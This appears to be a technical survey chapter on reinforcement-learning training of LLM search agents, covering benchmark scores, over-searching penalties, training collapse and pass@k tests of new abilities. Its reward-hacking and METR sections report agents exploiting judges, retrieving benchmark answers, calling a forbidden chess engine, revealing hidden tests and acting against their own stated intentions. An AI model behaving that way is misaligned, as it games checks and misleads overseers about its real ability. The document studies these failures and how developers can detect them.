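Agents can save time by searching in parallel. The Tongyi search tool accepts several queries in one call. Heavy Mode, which uses more compute, has several copies of the agent investigate the same question independently, each keeping its own summary. Another model then combines their final summaries and answers into one answer. It receives summaries because as few as two or three full histories could exceed the context limit.

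Heavy Mode raised the score on BrowseComp from 43.4% to 58.3%. Without Heavy Mode, at least one of three separate attempts was correct on 59.6% of questions. Much of the gain may therefore come from recognising the right answer among several attempts, though the team do not say how many copies Heavy Mode used for this score.

### Scores and who reported them

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes another developer's deep research agent, trained from an internal version of the company's Kimi model. The agent takes an average of 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, an improvement Moonshot credits almost entirely to reinforcement learning.

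The scores below are percentages from 2025. Developers reported the scores for their own systems, and the Tongyi team listed the scores for OpenAI's systems for comparison.

| System | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5 | 26.6 | listed by the Tongyi team |
| OpenAI o3 | 49.7 | 24.9 | listed by the Tongyi team |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4 | 32.9 | self-reported |
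| Tongyi, Heavy Mode | 58.3 | 38.3 | self-reported |
| Kimi-Researcher | not listed | 26.9 | self-reported |

The Tongyi team write that their agent consistently surpasses commercial systems including o3, but their own BrowseComp results contradict this. The agent leads the OpenAI systems on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores from different dates are not strictly comparable because the live web changes.

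BrowseComp-Plus reduces this problem by giving every agent the same fixed collection of web pages. In *Programmatic Search Agents*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five recent general-purpose models on the benchmark's 830 questions without extra training, though the models' developers may have trained them to search already. With an ordinary search tool, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 54.9% correctly. This figure is independent of the model's developer, but it can't be compared directly with scores on the original BrowseComp.

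The same experiments show how much a score can depend on the software around the model. In rollouts by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the last stage of the search software received 42.7% of the passages that supported an answer but did not pass them on to the agent. When a search returned no supporting passage, the researchers replaced one of the returned passages with a supporting one from the same page. The agent's success rate rose by 16.7 percentage points, and its further decisions to search fell by 64%.

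Qian and colleagues then let the models write small programs to filter and rearrange search results. This raised the average score on BrowseComp-Plus by 7.6 points over the ordinary search tool, without changing any model's weights.

The search engine can matter even more. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) uses a twelve-language version of BrowseComp-Plus. On its 70 English items, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 18.6% with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and 42.9% with a search engine that compares meanings. A developer who improves the search engine and the agent at the same time can easily credit the gain to the wrong one.

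### Search behaviours described as emergent

Researchers say that search agents learn to split up questions, check their findings, rewrite failed queries and stop when they have enough evidence. They support these claims mostly with selected examples.

The indirect evidence is strongest for splitting a question into parts. Jin and colleagues found that the number of searches rose during training and that their 7-billion-parameter agent improved most on multi-step questions. But they didn't count how often the agent split a question correctly. In one failure they published, the agent was asked about an award, submitted nearly the same long query three times, and then guessed.

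Jin and colleagues illustrate self-verification with a question about the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume. The agent identifies Britney Spears, reads that she was born in McComb, Mississippi, and then searches for the location of McComb. They interpret this last search as the agent checking its answer, but just before it, the agent writes that it needs to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" is in, so it may not have recognised that it already had the answer. Telling the two apart would require counting how often an extra search corrects a mistake.

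Evidence on rewriting queries is equally limited. In one example, the agent asks about two people at once, gets an unhelpful result and then looks them up separately. In the Cochran example, it repeats a failed query word for word. A handful of rollouts is too few to show which response became more common during training.

Some of these behaviours were also present before training. In *SIGHT*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to alternate between reasoning and searching. It made an average of 2.0 searches on multi-step questions and answered 18.1% correctly. After training with their method, the same model made almost the same number of searches, 1.95, but answered 37.8% correctly. Training therefore improved the searches or the answers that followed them.

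The Tongyi agent's mid-training data and the transcripts it learned to imitate both include examples of splitting a question, so this behaviour is not emergent even in the sense of appearing without demonstration. The Tongyi team publish a rising reward curve for reinforcement learning but no benchmark score for the model immediately before that stage, so it is unclear how much the stage contributed. Kimi-Researcher's large rise in score is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning improves performance, but testing whether it adds an ability would require giving the starting model many attempts to see whether it could already succeed.

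### When agents search too much

Stopping is the one behaviour that researchers have measured in detail, and a reward for correct answers seems to make agents worse at it. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with only this reward. By step 50, the agent was searching on almost every question, even when it could have answered from memory. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

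This follows from the reward, which is the same whether the agent searches once or four times. A search often helps and almost never hurts. In practice, though, each extra search takes time and money and may introduce misleading text.

Tang and colleagues tried to reduce unnecessary searches by subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's reward for every search. The agent stopped making necessary searches too, and training collapsed at around step 250. Any fixed rule also becomes outdated because the agent's knowledge changes. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

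SAAS therefore measures whether the current agent needs to search. For each training question, the agent makes some attempts with the search tool and some without it. The penalty depends on the results:

1. If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search incurs a penalty.
2. If no attempt without search succeeds but some attempts with search do, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number used in any successful attempt.
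3. In all other cases, there is no penalty.

In the second case, the reward for a correct answer is

$$R = 1 - \alpha \max(0,\; N - N_{\min}).$$

Here $N$ is the number of searches in the rollout, $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number in a successful attempt, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for an extra search. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the shortest successful attempt used two searches, a correct answer after three searches gets a reward of 0.9. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so a wrong answer never gets a higher reward for using fewer searches.

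The penalty starts only after accuracy has stopped improving. Without this delay, a 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 40.9% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the full method, because it learned to limit its searches before it had learned to use them. Deciding once, before training, which questions needed a search also lowered accuracy, to 42.8%.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues report the following averages over seven datasets, with GPT-4 judging the answers:

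| Training method | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched when memory was enough | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| Imitating selected rollouts | 45.7% | 1.56 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| StepSearch | 47.6% | 1.69 | 99.9% | 24.3% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100.0% | 19.5% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |

StepSearch trains the agent to plan its searches step by step. HiPRAG gives each search an intermediate reward based on how informative its result is. HiPRAG was slightly more accurate than SAAS but used more than twice as many searches, so over-searching in these tests mainly made the agents less efficient rather than less accurate. Even SAAS searched on nearly half of the questions it could have answered from memory.

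The questions in these datasets are also much easier than those in deep research. SAAS averaged 1.18 searches on one of the multi-step datasets and 1.30 on the hardest. On open questions, where sources disagree, penalising every search beyond the minimum could do harm. If one attempt finds the right answer on a poor website and stops there, its search count becomes the standard, and an attempt that confirms the answer elsewhere loses reward because its extra searches count as redundant.

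### Rewarding or guiding individual searches

An alternative to penalising extra searches is to measure what each search contributes. The usual measure is information gain, or how much a result increases the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. For a search result $o_t$, the version in SIGHT is

$$\text{IG}(o_t) = \log P(y^* \mid h_t, o_t) - \log P(y^* \mid h_t),$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer and $h_t$ is the history before the result. If a result raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the information gain is $\log 2.5 = 0.92$. If the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.15, it is −0.29.

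Zhong and colleagues don't use this number as a reward. They use it to decide where the agent should explore during training:

- If the gain is above 0.5, the software copies the rollout at that point and tells the copy that it has found critical information.
- If the gain is below 0, the software adds a hint to consider what is missing and write a new query.
- If a query closely repeats an earlier one, the software tells the agent to try different keywords.

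The update masks the hints. The aim is for the agent to learn to react in these ways without them, because they are unavailable after training, when there is no correct answer from which to calculate the gain.

SIGHT also makes the agent write a short note on the useful evidence after every search. A correct answer earns its F1 score, plus 0.1 if the agent searched at least once. If the answer is wrong but the notes contain the correct one, the agent earns 0.2. This rewards a good search followed by a wrong conclusion, but an agent could exploit it by filling its notes with possible answers.

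With the 7-billion-parameter model, SIGHT averaged 40.7% exact matches with 1.59 searches per question, while Search-R1 averaged 38.1% with 2.11. ARPO, which branches where the model is uncertain, averaged 39.8% with 2.15. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 512 questions, with 125 in the smallest, so each average has a sampling error of about one point. The accuracy difference between SIGHT and ARPO could be due to chance, but SIGHT used substantially fewer searches. With the 3-billion-parameter model, SIGHT had a larger lead over Search-R1, averaging 37.3% with 1.71 searches against 32.4% with 2.18.

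Branching accounted for only part of this. When Zhong and colleagues removed it from the smaller model's training, accuracy fell by 0.9 points and the number of searches rose to 2.07. Removing only the hints lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

These results aren't directly comparable with those for SAAS. A 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 made 1.25 searches per question in Tang and colleagues' tests and 2.11 in Zhong and colleagues' tests. The two groups also marked answers differently. SIGHT rewards at least one search on every question, whereas SAAS is designed to avoid searching when the agent already knows the answer.

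Using information gain directly as a reward works much like the belief reward in the Among Us experiment, except that the agent is rewarded for changes in its own beliefs instead of a listener's. Suppose three searches change the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.5, then leave it at 0.5, then raise it to 0.9. If the reward is the change in probability, the searches earn 0.3, 0 and 0.4. A useless search brings no reward but also no penalty, so this reward alone doesn't stop an agent from searching too much. A careful check that confirms what the agent already believes also earns little.

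The evidence for this kind of reward on hard questions is mixed. In the BrowseComp experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, IGPO, which gives this reward at each turn, did worse than ordinary GRPO. Mosaic, which measures the gain over whole sessions, did better.

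## Recognising when training has gone wrong

Developers usually watch the reward curve, which shows the average score at each training step. The curve can go flat, rise and then fall, or keep rising while the agent's behaviour gets worse. Each pattern has several possible causes, so developers also track other measurements and read sample rollouts.

Some changes during training are only noise, and the swings in the Werewolf rewards that Zhang and colleagues published may have been. Real changes are easier to see with a larger, fixed test. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 256 fixed prompts for each task. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 256 prompts, compared with 18 for a batch of eight games.

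### When the reward stops moving

GRPO gets no training signal from a group with identical scores, so a developer who sees a flat training curve can start by counting such groups. If the scores are all 1, the agent needs harder tasks. If they are all 0, the tasks may be too hard or even impossible.

In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in Search-R1, a common setup for search agents, lacked necessary evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. An agent trained with Search-R1's method failed every attempt at 1,624 of these questions and got every attempt right at 831, so these 2,455 questions used computing time without providing a learning signal. The other 866, which the agent answered correctly only some of the time, may have done more harm, because training probably reinforced guesses and answers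 from memory when the agent couldn't retrieve the evidence.

Adding the missing Wikipedia articles during training raised exact-match scores by 2 to 6 points. When the researchers trained only on questions answerable from both versions of Wikipedia, the results differed by at most about one point, so the missing articles explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues also claim that this gap is larger than the differences between training algorithms, which seems too strong because the best and worst of their four algorithms differed by almost 5 points on the same model.

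For tasks that are possible but too hard, developers can add demonstrations or partial credit. Fan and colleagues added quality scores to the reward, which raised accuracy on xbench, a benchmark for search agents, from 32% to 41%. However, accuracy on medium-difficulty GAIA questions fell from 36.5% to 30.8%.

A curve can also stay flat when the scores within each group vary, as in the Spyfall experiment by Zhang and colleagues. If the variation comes mostly from luck and other players' choices, rewarding individual votes or beliefs should help more than changing the games' difficulty. A flat win rate is normal in self-play.

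### The echo trap

Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: a gambling task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a walk across a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, and WebShop. On the gambling task and Sokoban, the agents' performance improved at first and then collapsed. Training on WebShop remained stable, possibly because the model was already fairly good at the task.

In the gambling task, the agent chose between options named after professions, such as "Teacher" and "Engineer". Early in training, it reasoned in varied ways about what the names suggested and which option would give a higher reward. Later, it repeated nearly the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this an echo trap. Reasoning that earns a reward becomes more common in the next batch, where training can reinforce it again, until the agent produces few alternatives to learn from.

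They tracked three warning signs:

- **Reward spread** is the standard deviation of the scores for repeated attempts at the same task. It shrinks when the attempts start to produce the same result.
- **Entropy** measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It normally declines smoothly as the agent learns, so a sudden rise or erratic movement is a bad sign.
- **Gradient size** shows how large a change to the weights a batch calls for. Once it spikes, even a small update can do great damage, and recovery is unlikely.

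A fall in reward spread was often the earliest warning sign. In Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward collapsed only at step 90, when the gradient also spiked. In the gambling task, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, the reward peaked at step 120, and the gradient spiked at step 170. In Sokoban, there was no advance warning because the spread and the average reward fell together near step 10.

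A small spread can also be a sign of success, because an agent that wins almost every time will have nearly identical scores. Developers therefore have to read the spread together with the average, and worry most when both are low.

The main remedy was to train only on the prompts with the largest reward spread. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the training data extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented collapse. GRPO benefited less. Removing the KL penalty and loosening the upper clipping limit also made training more stable. However, the Among Us players began producing random tokens when their KL penalty was too weak, so removing it is not safe for every task.

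### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

The follow-up study, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), found that entropy can miss a related failure, which it calls template collapse. An agent playing Werewolf might write "I should compare everyone's claims" in a hundred different ways. Its entropy would remain high because the wording varies, but the reasoning would fit any game.

The total variety in an agent's reasoning has two parts:

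$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

$X$ is the prompt, including the history so far, and $Z$ is the reasoning. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies when the prompt stays the same. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. In template collapse, the mutual information falls while the conditional entropy stays high.

The researchers estimate mutual information with a matching test. They take a passage of reasoning, compute the probability the model assigns to it after each prompt in the batch, and check whether the prompt that produced it gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that doesn't depend on the prompt would pass only 1.6% of the time. Checking the format of answers can't replace this test, because some agents kept producing almost perfectly formatted answers after their reasoning had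 become generic.

Mutual information fell before task performance did. Across training runs, one version of the measure correlated with success at +0.39, while correlations for entropy ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. Mutual information is therefore a useful warning sign, but far from a precise predictor. The runs also differed in how strongly the researchers filtered the training data, which may account for part of the correlation because filtering can raise both mutual information and success.

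The proposed cause is an imbalance between the reward and the regularisation terms in the update. When attempts at a task earn similar scores, the reward gives little useful direction, but the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still apply equally to every prompt. Over many updates, these terms can erase differences between the agent's responses to different prompts. To test this, the researchers trained separate models on the quarter of prompts with the highest reward variance and the quarter with the lowest. Training on the high-variance prompts led to success in 21.1% of Sokoban attempts, compared with 11.0% for the low-variance prompts.

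The remedy again selects prompts by reward variance, keeping those with the highest variance until they account for 90% of the batch's total. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the best success rate by an average of 6.9 points over four tasks. With GRPO, averaging the individual results gives a gain of about 2.4 points, although the paper lists 3.7. Training on fewer prompts also shortened each step by 26% to 41%.

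Filtering can hurt when all prompts have similar variance, because it then discards useful data. In Frozen Lake, it lowered GRPO's success rate by 3 points in the main comparison and by 5 in another setup. Filtering also stopped helping when 80% or more of the movement was random, since the variance then mostly reflected luck. Hidden-role games could have the same problem, because widely varying results may depend more on the other players than on the agent. Wang and colleagues tested only single agents, so they did not examine this.

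### Why search agents collapse

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found a different warning sign in agents trained in the style of Search-R1, a fall in the probability that the model assigned to its own successful rollouts. Training should increase this probability. Instead, it barely changed at first, then fell steadily between steps 60 and 120 while the reward kept rising. After that, it dropped quickly, entropy and gradient size rose sharply, and training collapsed. Response length and the share of valid searches stayed almost constant, so monitoring them would not have revealed the problem.

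Their explanation starts with GRPO's credit assignment, which penalises good queries in failed rollouts along with bad ones. By step 140, about 60% of failed rollouts began with a search that returned the same documents as a successful one. Training was therefore discouraging many of the actions needed for success.

Penalties do more damage as the model becomes less confident. Penalising a token with probability $p$ changes its logit in proportion to $1-p$, so the weight is 0.1 for a token at 90% and 0.7 for one at 30%. Each penalty can therefore make the next one stronger, until the model starts writing random tokens.

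Deng and colleagues penalise falls in the probability of an action, applying the penalty only to the tokens responsible. Average scores on question-answering tests were 45.2% higher than with ordinary GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% higher for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are relative gains over a method that tends to collapse in this setting, so they probably come more from keeping training stable than from a better way of searching.

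Other researchers emphasise different causes. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) attributes collapse to a sharp fall in the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the agent generated the batch. The signs are more frequent clipping and falling reward. An agent trained with a correction for this scored 10.6 points above Search-R1. Deng and colleagues may be describing the same process, since a fall in a token's probability also lowers its ratio. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including numerical errors, unfamiliar text in rollouts and sparse rewards. It also warns that Deng and colleagues' penalty may limit exploration.

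Developers can limit the damage without settling this debate. They can save copies of the weights regularly and, if the warning signs appear, return to a copy from before the decline and change the settings. That copy may need to be from well before the reward fell, because the probability of good rollouts can start falling much earlier than the reward does.

### When the reward rises but behaviour gets worse

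A rising reward shows that the agent is getting better at earning it, but anything the reward doesn't measure can get worse. Search-R1's reward, for example, depends only on the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested trained agents on questions with a known set of supporting documents. After training with Search-R1's method, an 8-billion-parameter agent retrieved 37.2% of these documents, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model, although its searches improved in one respect by overlapping less. An agent trained with GiGPO retrieved 49.6%, up from 40.0%.

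Reasoning can also deteriorate during training. In experiments by Wang and colleagues (2025), the average length of an agent's reasoning in Sokoban fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Some rollouts earned high rewards even though their reasoning was incoherent or described things that weren't there. However, an agent trained to act without reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles, almost as many as the 21.5% solved by one that reasoned, so shorter reasoning does not necessarily hurt performance.

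The crewmates that stayed silent to expose the imposter are a clearer failure, and so are search agents that run a search for nearly every question. To notice such changes, developers have to measure behaviour that doesn't affect the reward and read some of the highest-scoring rollouts.

### Reward hacking in search and games

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the reward's designer did not intend. When a language model judges the answers, an agent can learn what raises that judge's scores. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic undid a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions had never mentioned. The agents also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. A search agent could exploit a judge in similar ways, by hedging between several answers or adding an instruction to accept its answer. Developers can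 compare the judge's scores with exact-match scores or human grades on a sample of answers. If only the judge's scores are rising, the agent is probably exploiting the judge.

Agents can also find a benchmark's answers online. Phan and colleagues cite investigations into agents that retrieved reference solutions to public benchmarks. Their benchmark, CheatBench, plants similar opportunities. In its mathematics category, where tasks include proving an open conjecture independently, the nine agents tried to cheat in 52% to 98% of episodes, for example by opening a planted proof.

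An agent that finds a web page containing a benchmark question and its answer may have broken no rule, just as looking up an existing proof would be reasonable if a user only wanted the proof. But the agent's score no longer measures its research ability. Developers can block known copies of the benchmark, use a fixed document collection, and check the search logs for pages that quote the question.

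An agent can win a game because its opponent breaks the format rules. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) describes a board-game tournament where an illegal or unreadable move loses the game. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model forfeited 121 of its 160 games, so opponents could beat it most of the time by making legal moves. After GRPO training, the model forfeited none of its 154 games. Part of its higher rating therefore came from following the format.

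The trained model had also learned to play. In completed games, 77% of its moves were optimal, and it drew all 16 games against one of the commercial models. Reporting forfeits separately helps readers distinguish skill at the game from success in avoiding forfeits. Another solution is to let players correct format errors. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), the game software explains the error and lets the model try again.

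An agent may also break the rules itself. In CheatBench's chess and Go games, the agent starts from a favourable position against another model and can find the address of a game-playing engine. Calling the engine counts as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to cheat in these games, while GPT-6 Astra tried in 25% of episodes, GPT-6 Sol in 82% and Grok 4.7 in 100%.

Cheating rates depend on what the task appears to allow. An earlier chess test by another researcher asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms available. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to show their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. CheatBench tests finished models in staged situations, so it can't show which part of their training produced the cheating. A low score doesn't rule out kinds of cheating that the benchmark doesn't test.

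An agent's stated intentions are not a reliable guide to its behaviour. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission and then opened the file in its next action. Developers therefore need records of what an agent does as well as what it writes. Once they find a loophole, they can close it and resume training from weights saved before the agent began using it. Early detection is more valuable because reward hacking in one task can also affect behaviour in others.

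### How cheating distorts a measure of ability

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

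| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although they differ only in how they treat cheating. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

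METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results and the general trend. OpenAI supplied those results and had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model cheated, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect more serious problems. If later models appear to cheat less, developers will have to find out whether the models actually cheat less or have learned to hide it.

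### Symptoms, checks and remedies

| What the developer sees | Possible cause | What to check | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward, identical scores within groups | Tasks are too easy, too hard or impossible | Whether the scores are all 0 or all 1, and whether the evidence is available | Different tasks, demonstrations, partial credit or a more complete document collection |
| Flat reward, varied scores within groups | Luck or other players decide the result | Scores for individual decisions, and results against a fixed opponent | Intermediate rewards and more games |
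| Reward rises, then falls | Repetitive reasoning, or penalties for good actions in failed rollouts | Reward spread, entropy, gradient size and the probability of successful rollouts | Filtering by reward spread, protecting good actions, or returning to earlier weights |
| Varied wording, but generic reasoning | The reward has too little influence on the update | Whether the reasoning can be matched to its prompt | Filtering by reward spread, if it differs between prompts |
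| Reward rises, but behaviour gets worse | The reward omits something important, or the agent exploits a loophole | High-scoring rollouts, action logs, forfeits and a second grader | Changing the reward, closing the loophole and resuming from earlier weights |

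## Testing whether the model has gained a new ability

An agent that scores higher after training may have learned to solve problems the original model could never solve, or it may just be more reliable on problems the original solved occasionally. Average accuracy can't distinguish between these two cases. If it rises from 30% to 60%, the agent could be solving twice as many problems, or the same problems twice as often. Researchers therefore give both models many attempts at each problem and compare which problems each model solves at least once.

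### Counting success over many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A problem with a 2% success rate has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@64 of 73% and a pass@256 of 99%.

Researchers don't know $p$, so they make $n$ attempts, count the successes $c$, and estimate

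$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all failures. If 2 of 64 attempts succeed, the estimated pass@8 is 24%. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate is 1 for every problem the model solved at least once and 0 for the rest.

A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it can solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Experiments can only approximate this set, because a model that fails a problem 64 times may still solve it on the hundredth attempt.

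### The original model catches up on single replies

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Each attempt at a problem was a single reply, which software checked. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but the originals caught up as $k$ grew and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

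Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose the original model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and the trained model solves A on 90% and B never. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found that pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% over a single training run, while pass@256 fell.

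They conclude that training made existing solutions more frequent and added no new ones. On one mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost no problems that the original could not. The original also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model that had learned to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its own original version at every $k$.

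Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When the researchers made the trained model's sampling as random as the original's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning could add abilities. They suggest that current methods may explore too little, and that models may need to interact with an environment over many turns to find anything new.

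### Objections to the result

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. It compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, ordinary pass@k showed the original model catching up, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure up to $k = 1{,}024$. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

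There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each one several times. Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions by hand. The original model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, which were among the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass every test by guessing. Guessing may therefore inflate the original model's scores on hard mathematics problems, but it doesn't explain the whole result.

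Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for correct answers should favour correct reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, and let correct and faulty reasoning lead to the right answer with probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of an attempt with correct reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is +1.46, and the average for faulty reasoning is −0.36. Correct reasoning should therefore become more common whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. But $p$ must be above zero to begin with, so the formula explains how a rare ability becomes common and not how a new one appears.

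The total number of solvable problems can also fall while the model learns to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but other problems stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Measuring such gains requires a careful control, because a problem with a 0.2% success rate has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts. The original model would solve about 40% of such problems in another 256 attempts, without any training.

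The choice of training problems matters too. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while a curriculum designed around the limits of the model's ability raised it by 9.8 points. Yue and colleagues' finding therefore seems to reflect common training methods rather than a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

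### Adding the turn budget

An agent's chance of success also depends on how many actions it may take. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced Pass@(k,T) to measure both:

$$\text{Pass@}(k,T) = \Pr\left[\text{at least one of } k \text{ attempts, each with at most } T \text{ turns, succeeds}\right].$$

In the experiment, $T$ is the maximum number of searches the agent can make before its final answer. At $T = 0$ the agent can't search, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k.

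Zhai and colleagues call the question about the nationality of the director of *Black Orpheus* a bridge question, because the second query depends on the first result. Without searching, the original model correctly answered 1% of 100 such questions in one attempt and 3% in 64 attempts. With 64 attempts, it answered 67% when allowed one search, 76% with two and 77% with five. More attempts therefore couldn't replace the first search. But the model answered most of the questions with only one search, which contradicts Zhai and colleagues' claim that no number of attempts can make up for a missing second search. It probably recalled the missing fact from memory or guessed it.

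A larger search budget can reduce the agent's success rate, even though the agent can leave turns unused. On questions that compare two things, the original model's success rate in a single attempt fell from 31.6% with two searches to 18.6% with five. It may have kept searching when it should have answered.

### A small gain on search questions

Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 HotpotQA questions, half comparison and half bridge. They trained one with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for an exactly matching answer. They trained the other to imitate 200 transcripts assembled from the dataset's notes on which passages contain the evidence. The search tool retrieved from only ten paragraphs per question, two of which were useful.

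Each model then made 64 attempts at 100 test questions of each type, with up to five searches per attempt. As a control, the researchers also tested the models on mathematics problems without search, a task that neither kind of training had covered.

| Questions | Original solved | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 (3 gained, 3 lost) | 89 (5 gained, 0 lost) |
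| Comparison | 82 | 86 (5 gained, 1 lost) | 85 (5 gained, 2 lost) |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 (5 gained, 1 lost) | 73 (3 gained, 7 lost) |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks where one step builds on another. They point out that on bridge questions, the trained model gained more from extra attempts than the original did. It scored slightly lower in a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), but moved ahead at around four attempts and led by 4 percentage points at 64. Yue and colleagues had seen the opposite pattern, in which the trained model led with few attempts but fell behind with many.

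A sign test shows how much weight the counts can bear. It considers only the questions on which two models differ, and assumes that without a real effect each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 then has a probability of

$$p = 2 \times \frac{6 + 1}{2^6} \approx 0.22.$$

The gain over the original model on bridge questions could therefore easily be chance. There is decent evidence, though, that reinforcement learning and imitation had different effects. Reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that imitation didn't, and imitation solved one that reinforcement learning didn't ($p \approx 0.02$). Compared with the original model, imitation lost seven questions and gained three, but that decline could also be chance ($p = 0.34$).

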